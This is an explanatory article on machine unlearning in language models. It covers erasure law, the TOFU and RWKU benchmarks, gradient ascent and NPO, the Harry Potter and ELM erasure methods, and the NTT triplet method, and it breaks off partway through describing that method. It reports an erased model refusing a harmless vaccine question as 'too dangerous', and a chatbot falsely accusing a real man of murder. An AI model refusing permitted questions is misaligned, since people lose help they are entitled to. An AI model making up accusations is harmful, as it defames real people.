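# Removing Whole Concepts from Language Models with Facts the Models Generate Themselves

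## Background: how a language model is made to forget

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen information but keeps its other abilities. The information might be a private person's address, the text of a copyrighted novel or advice on building a biological weapon. Computer scientists first worked on unlearning for classifiers, programs that sort pictures or records into categories, where the thing to remove was a batch of training examples. It is harder to define what to remove from large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

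### Facts without records

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine these probabilities. During training, a program feeds the model a passage, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. After enough passages, the model completes "The capital of Finland is" with "Helsinki", although nobody programmed that fact into it.

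An administrator could remove the fact from a database by deleting its row, but a language model has no rows. In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates Europe's data protection regulators, describes personal data as "absorbed" in a model's parameters. It adds that models usually hold no records that anyone could isolate, only numbers that represent statistical relationships in the training data.

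The same weights also contribute to many other predictions, so spoiling one answer tends to make related answers worse. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a model to forget a few invented authors, and its answers about other invented authors also became much worse. Its answers about real authors worsened less, and its general knowledge hardly changed.

### The retraining ideal

The clean way to make a language model forget some of its training data is to remove that data and train a new model on the rest. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, define unlearning by this standard: the altered model should behave as if it had never seen the deleted examples.

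The forget set holds the texts or question-answer pairs that an unlearning method trains the model to forget, and the retain set holds texts or questions that represent what the model should still know. In the textbook case, the two sets together make up all the training data, but in practice the retain set is usually a small sample.

Two training runs on identical data give different weights because training involves chance, so comparing weights one by one cannot show whether unlearning succeeded. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), therefore defines exact unlearning in terms of probability, requiring the procedure to produce each possible set of weights as often as retraining would. Most experiments can show only agreement on a finite list of test questions, which does not meet this definition.

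Nobody retrains a large model for each request, because the cost is prohibitive (Pan and Wang, 2026, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*). Retraining without the data also requires knowing which data to leave out.

### What the law asks for

Much of the pressure to make language models forget comes from privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, under certain conditions, to have an organisation erase their personal data. Whether this right applies to a model depends on whether the model contains personal data, which regulators must decide case by case, according to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data, and an insignificant likelihood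 that someone could obtain such data by querying the model. Extraction includes deducing the data from the model itself, with little or no querying. So a model that no longer outputs someone's data when queried could still fail the extraction test.

If a developer processed personal data unlawfully, regulators can order it to erase part of the training data or, if that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model. The EDPB's opinion lists unlearning techniques, which try to remove or suppress personal data after training, among the safeguards that go beyond what the law requires and can help a developer justify its processing. The opinion does not treat them as a proven way to satisfy an erasure request.

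According to the law firm Hunton, France's regulator, the CNIL, expects people to be able to exercise their rights over the model as well as the training data, unless the model is anonymous. *CNIL’s Recommendations on AI and the GDPR* lists two ways of answering such requests, retraining and filters. The trade publication PPC Land reports that the CNIL accepts periodic retraining, so that one run can deal with many requests. A filter on a model's output doesn't change the weights, so the French guidance allows a remedy that removes nothing from the model.

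There has been little enforcement. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI 15 million euros in 2024, but Xu and colleagues note that the decision was set aside after a court challenge. The rules may also change. In October 2026 the EU's member states agreed a negotiating position that would let developers rely on "legitimate interest" to train AI on personal data without asking for consent. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) stresses that this is not yet law and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the member states would keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. If that definition survives the negotiations, the argument over what a model's weights contain will continue much as before.

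### From a name to a forget set

Someone who asks a developer to erase their data gives a name, because they could hardly know which sentences the model learned from. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (Yamashita, Yamanaka et al., 2025), a paper from the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, divides unlearning into two steps, identifying the target data and then training the model to forget it. Most research has focused on the second step. For a person or an event, the first step is the hard one because the relevant facts are scattered across many documents, and it is often unclear which documents the model learned each fact from. The original training data is also frequently no longer available to search.

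In *RWKU*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) compare finding every source of a single fact to searching for a needle in a haystack. They also worry that if the forget set consists of private or copyrighted text, whoever runs the unlearning has to handle that text again, which creates another chance for it to leak.

In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's regulator that ChatGPT had accused a named Norwegian man of murdering two of his children. ChatGPT had made up the accusation and mixed it with details resembling his real life. The complaint is now pending with Ireland's regulator, as Jansen recounts in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026). Presumably no document in the training data contains the accusation, so even a thorough search of the data would find nothing to put in a forget set, while the model could go on producing the claim.

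### TOFU: a test with the forget set supplied

Researchers who want to study the second step alone need a case where the first is trivial. Maini and colleagues built one, the benchmark TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), from 200 fictitious authors, each with 20 question-answer pairs written by the language model GPT-4. They gave GPT-4 each author's birthplace, birth year, genre, parents' occupations and other details in advance. An earlier version without these instructions had produced similar writers, most of them born in the 1970s, with books about whispers and tides.

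The researchers first teach an existing model all 4,000 pairs by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further. For Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, this raised the overlap between its answers and the reference answers from 0.36 to 0.98 on a scale up to 1. The model then has to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and remember the rest.

Because the model learned the invented facts only through this short fine-tuning, the ideal of retraining without the forgotten data becomes practical. The researchers create a reference model by fine-tuning the same starting model on the retain set alone. For every question about a forgotten author, they compute how probable wrong answers are relative to a paraphrase of the right one, in both the unlearned model and the reference model. They then compare the two sets of ratios with a standard statistical test (Kolmogorov-Smirnov), whose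 p-value is the "forget quality". By the usual convention, a value above 0.05 means that the test does not distinguish the unlearned model from one never trained on the forgotten authors. This is weaker than showing that the two are the same, particularly in the smallest task, where 2 authors supply only 40 questions.

A second score, "model utility", combines nine measurements on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. It is a harmonic mean, so a single result near zero makes the whole score low. None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried did well on both scores.

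*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models. TOFU suits its original purpose of imitating the case of a private individual who appears in a single article. It is much less like a request to forget someone whom a model has learned about from thousands of pages. Maini and colleagues acknowledged that finding the forget set is a major challenge in the real world and that their benchmark provides it.

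### Four training objectives

Training a model to forget the text in a forget set requires an objective, a quantity that the training program makes as small as it can. If x is a prompt and y is the text to forget, then p(y|x) is the probability that the current model assigns to y after x. Ordinary training minimizes −log p(y|x), which makes y more probable.

Gradient ascent turns this round and minimizes

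L = log p(y|x)

averaged over the forget set. The idea is to run the original training backwards. The trouble is that log p has no lowest value: as p approaches zero, the logarithm falls without limit, so there is always something left to gain. Zhang and colleagues work through a toy classifier in which the push on the weights is proportional to 1 − p. When the model is 99 percent sure of the answer, that factor is 0.01. When it has all but lost the answer, the factor is 0.99. Training therefore pushes hardest on exactly those examples that need no more pushing. In full-size models the result is what they call catastrophic collapse, in which the model soon produces gibberish on every subject. When they used gradient ascent to remove 1 percent of the TOFU authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth training step and then fell drastically. One can stop early, but they found no pattern that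 would tell anyone when.

Gradient difference adds a counterweight. With subscript f for the forget set and r for the retain set, it minimizes

L = log p(y_f|x_f) − log p(y_r|x_r)

so that each step lowers the probability of a text to forget and raises that of a text to keep. This helps, but the first term still has no floor.

Refusal training takes another route and teaches a new answer. It minimizes

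L = −log p("I do not know"|x_f) − log p(y_r|x_r)

where Maini and colleagues used a hundred variants of the refusal. The old answer does not appear in the formula. It loses probability after this particular prompt, because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, but nothing in the objective bears directly on other ways of asking. Zhang and colleagues also observed that models trained in this fashion tend to plead ignorance of common knowledge.

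Negative preference optimization, or NPO, is Zhang and colleagues' own proposal. It descends from a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and it keeps only the rejected half. Let r now stand for the current probability of y divided by the probability that the original model gave it, so that r = 1 at the start and falls as forgetting proceeds. NPO minimizes

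L = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive constant that the researcher picks. This loss cannot fall below zero. To see how hard it pushes, take the gradient, the vector that tells the training program how to move each weight. The chain rule gives

∇L = (2/β) · β r^(β−1) ∇r / (1 + r^β)

and since the original model is fixed, ∇r = r ∇log p. Substituting,

∇L = [2r^β / (1 + r^β)] ∇log p(y|x)

The last factor is the gradient of gradient ascent, so NPO is gradient ascent with an adjustable weight. At r = 1 the weight is 2/2 = 1, and the two methods take the same first step. With β = 1, once the text has fallen to a hundredth of its original probability (r = 0.01), the weight is 0.02/1.01, or about 0.02. By then NPO has almost stopped lowering the probability, while gradient ascent would continue at full strength. As β shrinks towards zero, the weight stays close to 1 for longer and NPO approaches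 gradient ascent. At β = 0.1 and r = 0.01, for example, the weight is still about 0.77.

The ratio r refers to the whole text, whose probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A 20-token answer therefore reaches r = 0.01 when each token keeps about 80% of its original probability, since 0.8^20 ≈ 0.01. A token that started at 0.9 would then be at about 0.7 and would still be the most likely token. Real training does not lower every token's probability equally, but with a large β the push can still fade while the old answer remains the most likely one.

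On the task of forgetting 10 percent of the TOFU authors, Zhang and colleagues found that only NPO combined with a retain term kept forget quality above 0.05 while largely preserving utility. To their surprise, giving the retain term more weight also improved forgetting, although too much weight reversed the gain. They conjecture that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the particular facts.

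*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) compared the two methods' effects on the targeted data and found that gradient ascent removes it more effectively than the gentler method. Neither method has replaced the other, and Pan and Wang used both as representative methods in 2026, with and without training on a retain set.

### Triplets and graphs

All four formulas assume that the forget text is supplied. RWKU, the benchmark by Jin and colleagues, does not supply it and gives the unlearning method only the model and the target's name. The targets are 200 famous real people whom existing models already learned about in their original training. More than 13,000 questions test what the model can still produce about these people, and about 11,000 more test closely related knowledge that it should keep.

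A list of single facts could fill the empty forget set. A knowledge triplet is a fact written as (subject, relation, object), such as (Finland, capital, Helsinki), and a collection of triplets makes a knowledge graph. In a drawing of one such graph, an arrow labelled "place of birth" runs from a dot for Jean Sibelius to a dot for the town of Hämeenlinna, and another, labelled "composed", runs from Sibelius to *Finlandia*. An arrow labelled "country" leads from Hämeenlinna to Finland, and one labelled "capital" leads from Finland to Helsinki. Forgetting Sibelius would mean losing his dot and the two arrows attached to it. The model should still know that Helsinki is Finland's capital, but removing only the facts about Sibelius is much harder in the model's weights than in the drawing.

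The drawing shows what a model can be brought to state, not where its weights store it. For years, researchers have used triplets to test which facts a model has learned, by turning each one into a sentence with a gap and checking whether the model fills it correctly. Others use triplets for knowledge editing, which changes the weights to give a fact a new object, such as a different birthplace. Editing could in principle remove facts too, but Yamashita and colleagues point out that, as with ordinary unlearning, someone must first write down every fact to change.

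## What counts as forgetting a concept

Yamashita and colleagues define a concept as an entity, such as a person or an event, plus every fact that the model directly associates with it, as in the drawing of Sibelius and the facts around him. This definition lets a tester check, at least in part, whether the model has forgotten him.

Other researchers instead define the target as a body of text, as whatever the model itself would assign to a subject, or as all the training examples that deal with that subject. A model can pass by one definition and fail by another, so a claim that it has forgotten someone means little unless the reader knows which definition applies.

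### A concept as a set of triplets

The concept U for a target entity e is the set of all triplets (s, r, o) in the model's internal knowledge where s = e or o = e. If the target is Harry Potter, U contains (Harry Potter, studied at, Hogwarts) and (J. K. Rowling, created, Harry Potter), but not (Hogwarts, located in, Scotland).

Now write x for a prompt, M(x) for the model's answer, x + M(x) for the prompt with the answer attached, and g for a function that lists the triplets a piece of text expresses. Yamashita and colleagues require that

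for every prompt x and every triplet t in U: if t ∉ g(x), then t ∉ g(x + M(x))

For a model to count as having forgotten a concept, its answer to any prompt, read together with that prompt, must not express a fact about the concept that the prompt alone did not. A model that has forgotten Sibelius can still summarize a biography of him that someone pastes in, because the facts are in the prompt.

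The formula joins the answer to the prompt because an answer by itself may be just a name. Yamashita and colleagues give the example "Who defeated Voldemort?". Neither the question, which is a triplet missing its subject (?, defeated, Voldemort), nor the answer "Harry Potter" contains a fact about Harry Potter. Together they give (Harry Potter, defeated, Voldemort), which belongs to U, so the model fails. It would pass with "I don't know" or "Dumbledore", because neither answer produces a triplet in U.

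### Node and edge unlearning

Nobody can try every possible prompt, so Yamashita and colleagues test two families of prompts. Both give the model part of a triplet and leave it to fill in the rest.

Deleting e from any triplet (e, r, o) in U leaves a prompt like the one about Voldemort, with a relation and an object but no name. Since g(x) cannot contain the full triplet, the requirement applies, and the answer e would break it. The model therefore must not name the target entity when given facts about it, which is node unlearning.

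Deleting o instead turns the prompt into "Where did Harry Potter study?". The answer "Hogwarts" would complete the triplet and break the requirement. Edge unlearning therefore requires the model not to give facts about the target entity when someone names it. In the drawing, node unlearning corresponds to erasing the dot, and edge unlearning to erasing the arrows.

A model that fails either condition also fails the general requirement, but a model can meet both conditions and still fail it. "How are Harry Potter and Voldemort connected?" supplies both entities and leaves out the relation, which neither family covers. "Tell me about a famous wizard" supplies no part of a triplet, and the model might still answer with a complete one. Both families also treat the target as the subject, so for a fact like (J. K. Rowling, created, Harry Potter) a tester has to swap the subject and object. Yamashita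 and colleagues concede that their two conditions miss some cases and present the conditions as a practical approximation.

### Gaps in the definition

The weakest part of the formula is g, because nobody has an exact function for extracting facts from text. Yamashita and colleagues suggest using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with a suitable prompt. Suppose an unlearned model answers the Voldemort question with "the boy with the lightning scar". If the extractor uses only the words in the answer, it will find no mention of Harry Potter, and the answer will pass. The answer will fail if the extractor also uses information about the books to identify the boy. Yamashita and colleagues restrict a concept to triplets that include the target's name, which seems to favour the literal reading.

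Yes-or-no questions such as "Did Harry Potter defeat Voldemort?" cause a different problem because they contain the whole fact. If g extracts that fact from the question, the exemption for prompts applies and the model may answer "yes", but if g extracts facts only from assertions, answering "yes" is a violation. Multiple-choice tests have the same problem because they list the right answer among the options. The same model can therefore count as having forgotten Harry Potter under one extractor and not under another.

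Some facts lie more than one step away from the concept. Answering "In which country was the composer of *Finlandia* born?" with "Finland" relies on a fact about Sibelius, but neither the question nor the answer names him. Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, raises a similar case about a living person, the Microsoft engineer Mark Russinovich. Would a model still remember Russinovich if a prompt about a discoverer of the Sony rootkit, hidden software on music CDs, led it to mention the book *Windows Internals*? Neither the prompt nor the answer names him, yet many software engineers would recognize him at once. Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge that their definition covers only one-step facts. They also leave out procedures, such as how to make a bomb, which do not break up neatly into triplets. The definition therefore suits a request about a person much better than an attempt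 to remove a dangerous skill.

A model that says nothing satisfies the requirement. If M(x) is always empty, x + M(x) is just x, so any triplet missing from g(x) is still missing, and the model counts as having forgotten every person. A model that produces gibberish on every subject, as happens after too much gradient ascent, would nearly satisfy the requirement too. A second requirement is therefore needed, that the model keep its other knowledge. Yamashita and colleagues check this by asking the same kinds of question about other entities and by running general tests of ability.

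This problem extends beyond triplets. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) find that an unlearning algorithm could meet a strict mathematical version of the retraining ideal by producing the same output for every input. They therefore have to add the condition that the algorithm return nearly the same model it received when the list of things to delete is empty.

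The requirement also permits false statements about the target, because it bans only triplets in U. A model that invents a whole new life for the target would pass. This hardly matters for a fictional wizard, but it matters for someone like the Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely called a murderer, whose complaint was entirely about an invented life. U holds what the model "knows", whether or not it is true, so it could include a false accusation that the model repeats consistently, but not a new falsehood that appears only after unlearning.

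Finally, the formula constrains only a model's outputs, not its weights. Some researchers look for concepts as vectors in the weights, and European regulators ask whether someone could extract personal data from a model without querying it. A model could satisfy the formula for every prompt and still fail the regulators' test.

### A body of text as the target

The best-known attempt to remove a concept from a language model, *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023), came two years before the NTT definition. Eldan and Russinovich (the same Russinovich as in Shostack's example) tried to make Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter novels. Their target was a body of text consisting of the books, about 2.1 million tokens, and another million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them. They wanted the model to behave as if it had never been trained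 on that text.

Eldan and Russinovich first considered training in reverse on the books, which penalizes the model for predicting their text, and gave two reasons why it fails. In the sentence "Hello. My name is Harry", the model predicts "Harry" partly because it has learned how people introduce themselves, so penalizing that prediction makes it worse at handling "my name is". And in "Harry Potter's two best friends are", penalizing "Ron" for many steps would make "Hermione" the most likely word. The model needs a different prediction to train towards, so they asked what a model that had never read the books would predict at each token. They call this the generic prediction.

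No such model was available, so they approximated it in two ways. One was to train a copy of the model further on the books, which made it even more inclined to talk about Harry Potter. They then compared the two models' logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities:

v_generic = v_baseline − α · ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and α was 5. Suppose that after "Harry Potter studies" the baseline gives "magic" a score of 6 and "law" a score of 4, and the extra training changes these to 7 and 3.5. The generic score for "magic" is 6 − 5 × 1 = 1, while "law" keeps its 4 because its score did not rise, so "law" now ranks above "magic". The trick fails where the baseline already scores the Potter answer so high that more training hardly changes the score.

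For those cases, the researchers rewrote the books, using GPT-4 to pick out about 1,500 distinctive names and phrases and supply a bland substitute for each, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts, "Skyball" for Quidditch and "Jon" for Harry. They ran the original model on the rewritten text, recorded its predictions, combined them with the logit formula, and trained the model to make the resulting predictions after the original text. They described the aim as forgetting the "link" between the entity "Harry Potter" and the entity "magic". Such a link closely resembles an edge in the NTT graph, although the researchers did not use a graph.

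The training took about one GPU-hour, compared with 184,000 to build the model. Eldan and Russinovich then gave the retrained model 300 prompts drawn from the books and computed a familiarity score from how often its completions revealed knowledge of them. The score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, with only small losses on standard tests of reasoning. When asked "Who is Harry Potter?", the retrained model described him as a British actor, writer and director. They did find a few leaks. The model still gave the meaning of "Mudblood", the insult for wizards with non-magical parents, and its list of fictional schools included Hogwarts, which it placed in a "Harry Hex" series. They suspected that these leaks came from other training material, such as text about merchandise or the theme park, and they released the model so that others could try to draw out more.

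Shostack did so in about a dozen attempts. Of the ten answers in his main count, two named Harry Potter outright. One explained that "muggle" comes from the "Harry Potter book series by Terry Pratchett". This is a failure by the NTT definition, since the prompt and answer together link "muggle" to Harry Potter. The wrong author would not count as a failure, because the original model attributed the books to J. K. Rowling, so the triplet that credits Pratchett is not in U. Ten prompts are too few to show how often such leaks happen, but they refute the claim that the researchers had erased the model's ability to recall Potter content. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports a correct answer when the model was asked in Russian who Harry Potter was.

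Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, tested the model more thoroughly, with more mixed results. On Eldan and Russinovich's own measure, the forgetting held up. The model's familiarity was 77 percent below the original's, and it stayed lower when the researchers tried jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions), gave hints from the books, or asked in Spanish and Russian. The comparison in those two languages is weak, though, because the original model did so badly in them.

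But when Lynch and colleagues tested the model on trivia questions, it did almost as well as the original at choosing between two answers and slightly better on short-answer questions. They argue that the familiarity score overstates the method's success because a model scores high only by producing Potter-specific words, which the training taught it to avoid. After further training on 8,000 sentences, roughly a tenth of the books, the model's familiarity came close to the original's starting level. The model had also lost familiarity with English mythology and the production of the Potter films, neither of which it was meant to forget.

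The choice of target partly explains this. A model that learns to continue passages from a book differently may not answer quiz questions differently, because the questions look nothing like a novel. The books also have unusually many invented words for GPT-4 to find and replace. Eldan and Russinovich doubted that their technique would work as well on non-fiction, where the content is more often an idea than a name.

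### The model's own judgment as the target

A language model can also serve as a classifier. Adding "Here is a text about biology" before a passage makes a page from a biology textbook more probable and a finance article less probable. This change in probability roughly measures how strongly the model associates the passage with biology. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) use it to define what a model should forget. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), trains the model to avoid text that it would attribute to an expert on the subject.

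They write two prefixes, one saying that the author is an expert on, for example, bioweapons and the other that the author is a novice. They then want to multiply the probability of each text X by the ratio P(novice|X) / P(expert|X). By Bayes' rule,

P(novice|X) / P(expert|X) = [P(X|novice) / P(X|expert)] · [P(novice) / P(expert)]

The last factor is the same for every X, so it drops out when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. Applied to the next token w, this gives the target distribution

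P_erased(w) ∝ P(w) · [P(w|novice) / P(w|expert)]^η

where η sets the strength of the change. The original model can compute everything on the right.

In a simplified example, only the tokens "magic" and "law" can follow "Harry Potter studies", with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. With the expert prefix the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and with the novice prefix they are 0.3 and 0.7. For η = 1, "magic" gets 0.8 × 0.3/0.9 ≈ 0.27 and "law" gets 0.2 × 0.7/0.1 = 1.4. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.16 for "magic" and 0.84 for "law".

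The full loss has three terms:

L = λ₁ L_erase + λ₂ L_retain + λ₃ L_fluency

L_erase is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of mismatch, between the new model's predictions and P_erased on texts about the subject. It is lowest when the two match, so this training has a definite endpoint, unlike gradient ascent. L_retain keeps the new model's predictions on other texts close to the original model's. L_fluency trains the new model on passages sampled from P_erased so that it writes readable prose when asked about the erased subject. The two largest models did just as well without L_fluency.

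Gandikota and colleagues tested ELM mainly on WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy measure of dangerous knowledge. They used MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, to measure what the models kept. Both tests have four options per question, so guessing scores about 25 percent. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after erasure.

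| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.4 → 29.7 | 44.3 → 27.2 | 58.5 → 56.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 71.2 → 33.3 | 45.3 → 26.6 | 62.1 → 57.2 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 71.3 → 32.2 | 46.7 → 27.2 | 63.7 → 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7 → 33.1 | 61.8 → 27.1 | 80.8 → 78.4 |

Without the retain term, Zephyr-7B's biology score fell even further, to 24.3, but its MMLU score was 23.6, about what guessing would give. The lower biology score therefore doesn't show better forgetting, because the model was at or near the silent model case.

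They also used ELM to remove knowledge of Harry Potter. On a four-option quiz, the original Llama-2-7B scored 66.4 percent, Eldan and Russinovich's model 58.6 percent, and the ELM model 38.3 percent. ELM removed far more of the knowledge, but its score was still well above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

ELM is attractive because it defines a concept without anyone having to list the facts that belong to it, but this also leaves no list to inspect. The boundary of "bioweapons" depends on what the model associates with the two prefixes, and Gandikota and colleagues report some loss on neighbouring subjects. In one of their examples, the erased model answers a question about vaccine development with the remark that it "sounds too dangerous to pursue", so a harmless use of the knowledge was lost along with the harmful one. ELM also still needs texts about the subject to train on, 5,000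 short samples for biology and 3,000 taken from the novels for Harry Potter. Someone who has only a name would have to find such texts, and it is doubtful whether a prefix naming "an expert on" a little-known private person would usefully shift a model's predictions.

### Retraining without the concept

The definitions so far describe how the model should behave after unlearning. Another approach is to compare it with the model that training would have produced without the data to be forgotten. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, extend this retraining ideal from a list of examples to a whole concept. Let D be the training data, S the examples provided for unlearning, and S_full all the examples in D that express the concept. Removing the influence of S alone means matching a model trained on D without S, while removing the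 concept means matching a model trained on D without S_full, even though the unlearning algorithm receives only S.

Suppose S is one of a thousand articles about Sibelius. A model retrained without S would know him just as well, so removing the article's influence should barely change the model, while removing the concept of Sibelius would require a major change. For the same reason, the ordinary retraining standard can disappoint a person who asks for erasure. It guarantees only that one document has no effect, and the model can still output their address if it learned it from another.

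In image classification, S_full is easy to find because every picture has a label. To see how a classifier behaves without having learned cats, someone can delete all the pictures labelled "cat" and retrain it. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) made this kind of comparison in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* and found that existing methods lowered the probability of the forgotten class but ignored how a retrained model divides its probability among the remaining classes. A retrained model might well call most cats dogs and hardly any of them trucks. An attacker who compares the probabilities of neighbouring classes can therefore tell that a model has unlearned something. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's method shifts the probabilities towards similar classes. On a standard set of small pictures, it narrowed the gap to retrained models by 19 percent on one attack and 46 percent on another, relative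 to the best earlier method.

Retraining determines what a model should say after forgetting a concept, which the NTT requirement leaves open. But the training data for language models has no labels that show what to remove. If a history of Finnish music mentions Sibelius once on page 200, someone has to decide whether to remove the book, the chapter or the sentence. Triantafillou and colleagues call their definition a sketch and admit that in practice nobody may be able to specify S_full. They add that researchers who work on large language models often don't control the training data, and that their forget sets may contain texts that were never in it. Triplets that a model generates about a target would often be absent from the training data too.

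### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML, think that removing entities should not be called unlearning. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for cases where someone specifies exactly which training data to delete, and where success means the resulting model is approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without that data. For everything else they propose terms such as suppression, editing, obfuscation or refusal. They class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression, and Eldan and Russinovich's work as editing.

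Their main argument is that requests about entities have no fixed content. "Forget Stephen King" could cover his life, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, may it still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France? Somebody has to decide, because the training data doesn't determine the answer. Yoon and colleagues extend the point to knowledge graphs, whose designers must also decide how far a deletion should spread. The same is true of the NTT definition, which sets a clear boundary at one step, though nothing about Sibelius or the data justifies that number over another.

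Yoon and colleagues also object to the common practice of judging success by how low a model scores on questions about the target. A model retrained without the deleted data may still answer some of those questions from context or from other documents, so a model that gets a few right is closer to the ideal than one that refuses them all. A model may also have learned a general ability from the deleted data. They imagine a company that trains a model on another firm's mathematical solutions without permission and must then remove them. If the model stops answering those problems but remains better at mathematics in general, the data still influences it.

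*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) is an example of the confusion that *Removing Whole Concepts* criticizes. It begins with the standard formula for retraining, in which the forget set is part of the training data. A few lines later, it uses "forget set" to mean the model's knowledge about certain entities. Knowledge is not a subset of a dataset, so the formula no longer specifies what to retrain on.

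Triantafillou and colleagues agree that "unlearning" covers two different problems. They would keep the word for the removal of concepts and call the deletion of particular data "untraining", because training means fitting particular examples and learning means generalising from them. The two groups' proposals to clarify the terminology, made within a few months of each other, therefore give "unlearning" opposite meanings.

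In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the most direct defence of judging a model by its outputs. They work data-blind, without access to the model's training data, and count a fact as memorized if the model consistently produces it over repeated samples when asked. They don't try to find the document it came from. A false statement also counts if the model keeps producing it, because users will see it whether or not it is true. Their definition would therefore cover a false accusation that a model consistently produces against a real person, even though there is no source document to delete.

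They give two reasons. The first is that unlearning changes "what a model discloses, not which document it read", but this assumes what Yoon and colleagues deny. The second, much stronger reason is that nobody can tell where a fact came from without the data. The only method available is membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to try to judge whether a given text was in its training data. Kim and colleagues note that it works hardly better than chance on pretraining data.

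Radić and colleagues show that even an exact forget set may not be enough to match the result of retraining. They study algorithms that receive only the trained model and the examples to delete. Suppose a learner returns the leftmost of the positive points on a line. One training set has points at 3, 5 and 8, and another has points at 3, 7 and 8, so the learner returns 3 for both. Retraining without the point at 3 would give 5 on the first set and 7 on the second. But an unlearning algorithm asked to delete that point receives identical inputs both times, so it cannot match both results.

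With N such training sets, the probabilities the algorithm assigns to the N well-separated answers add up to at most 1, so at least one answer gets no more than 1/N. Radić and colleagues derive from this a lower bound on ε, which measures the distance between the unlearned model and the retrained one and is zero when the two have the same distribution. If the algorithm stays close to its input when there is nothing to delete, ε must be at least roughly log N. For one standard type of classifier, no finite ε holds for all datasets.

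These are guarantees for every possible dataset, and the learners are far simpler than a language model. A learner that stored its whole training set could always work out the retrained model's answer, and language models do memorize a good deal of their training data. So the theorem does not rule out success in any particular case. But someone with only a model and a list of examples cannot generally claim to have met the retraining standard, and someone with only a model and the concept's name has even less information.

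Yoon and colleagues anticipate the complaint that retraining is infeasible, and they don't ask anyone to retrain a frontier model. They say researchers who can't compare against the ideal should compare against the best available substitute and state what it is, or else say that they are pursuing a different goal. They would even accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term, provided it has a qualifier such as "data" or "behaviour" and the evidence fits that qualifier.

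"Concept unlearning" is a defensible name by that test, because Yamashita and colleagues state that the model has to "suppress the output" of the target entity and its attributes. This goal concerns the model's behaviour, so a method that never sees the training data can at least try to meet it. However, Yamashita and colleagues also introduce concept unlearning with the law on erasure and the removal of training data's influence, and Yoon and colleagues find that sort of motivation misleading when the evidence consists of wrong answers.

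## How the triplet method works, step by step

A tester can check a model using the triplets that define a concept, but training requires text. The NTT method gets this text from the model itself.

Jin and colleagues had proposed a similar idea in June 2024, which was to let the original model write texts about the target and use them as a synthetic forget set for any existing unlearning method. The first NTT version works much the same way. A language model generates text about the target, and gradient ascent makes that text less probable. Yamashita, Miura and colleagues (2024) presented this version in *Concept Unlearning for Large Language Models* at a Japanese security symposium that October, and took an English version to a workshop at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

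This simple method has an obvious weakness. A free description contains only the facts that the model happens to produce when someone asks an open question. Asked about Sibelius, a model will probably write that he was a Finnish composer, and it may leave out his wife's name even if it could give the name when asked. The 2025 method of Yamashita and colleagues therefore keeps the descriptions and adds a list of single facts. In outline, it runs as follows:

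1. Ask the original model to describe the target, and store the descriptions.
2. Ask the current model for triplets about the target.
3. Discard the triplets that the original model calls false, and turn the others into sentences.
4. Change the weights to make the facts in those sentences less probable.
5. Change the weights again to make the stored descriptions less probable.
6. Go back to step 2.

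### Asking for triplets

The program prompts the current model with "Tell me about Harry Potter in knowledge triplet format", preceded by worked examples about Finland, Mary I of England and the film *My Neighbor Totoro*. The model then writes its list using greedy decoding, which means it picks the most probable token at each step.

Whenever the model starts a new line, the program inserts an opening bracket, the target's name and a comma:

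(Harry Potter,

The model can then only continue with a relation and an object. Otherwise it might switch to another subject, because the worked examples do. A partly unlearned model might also write about something else altogether. The program stops after a fixed number of tokens.

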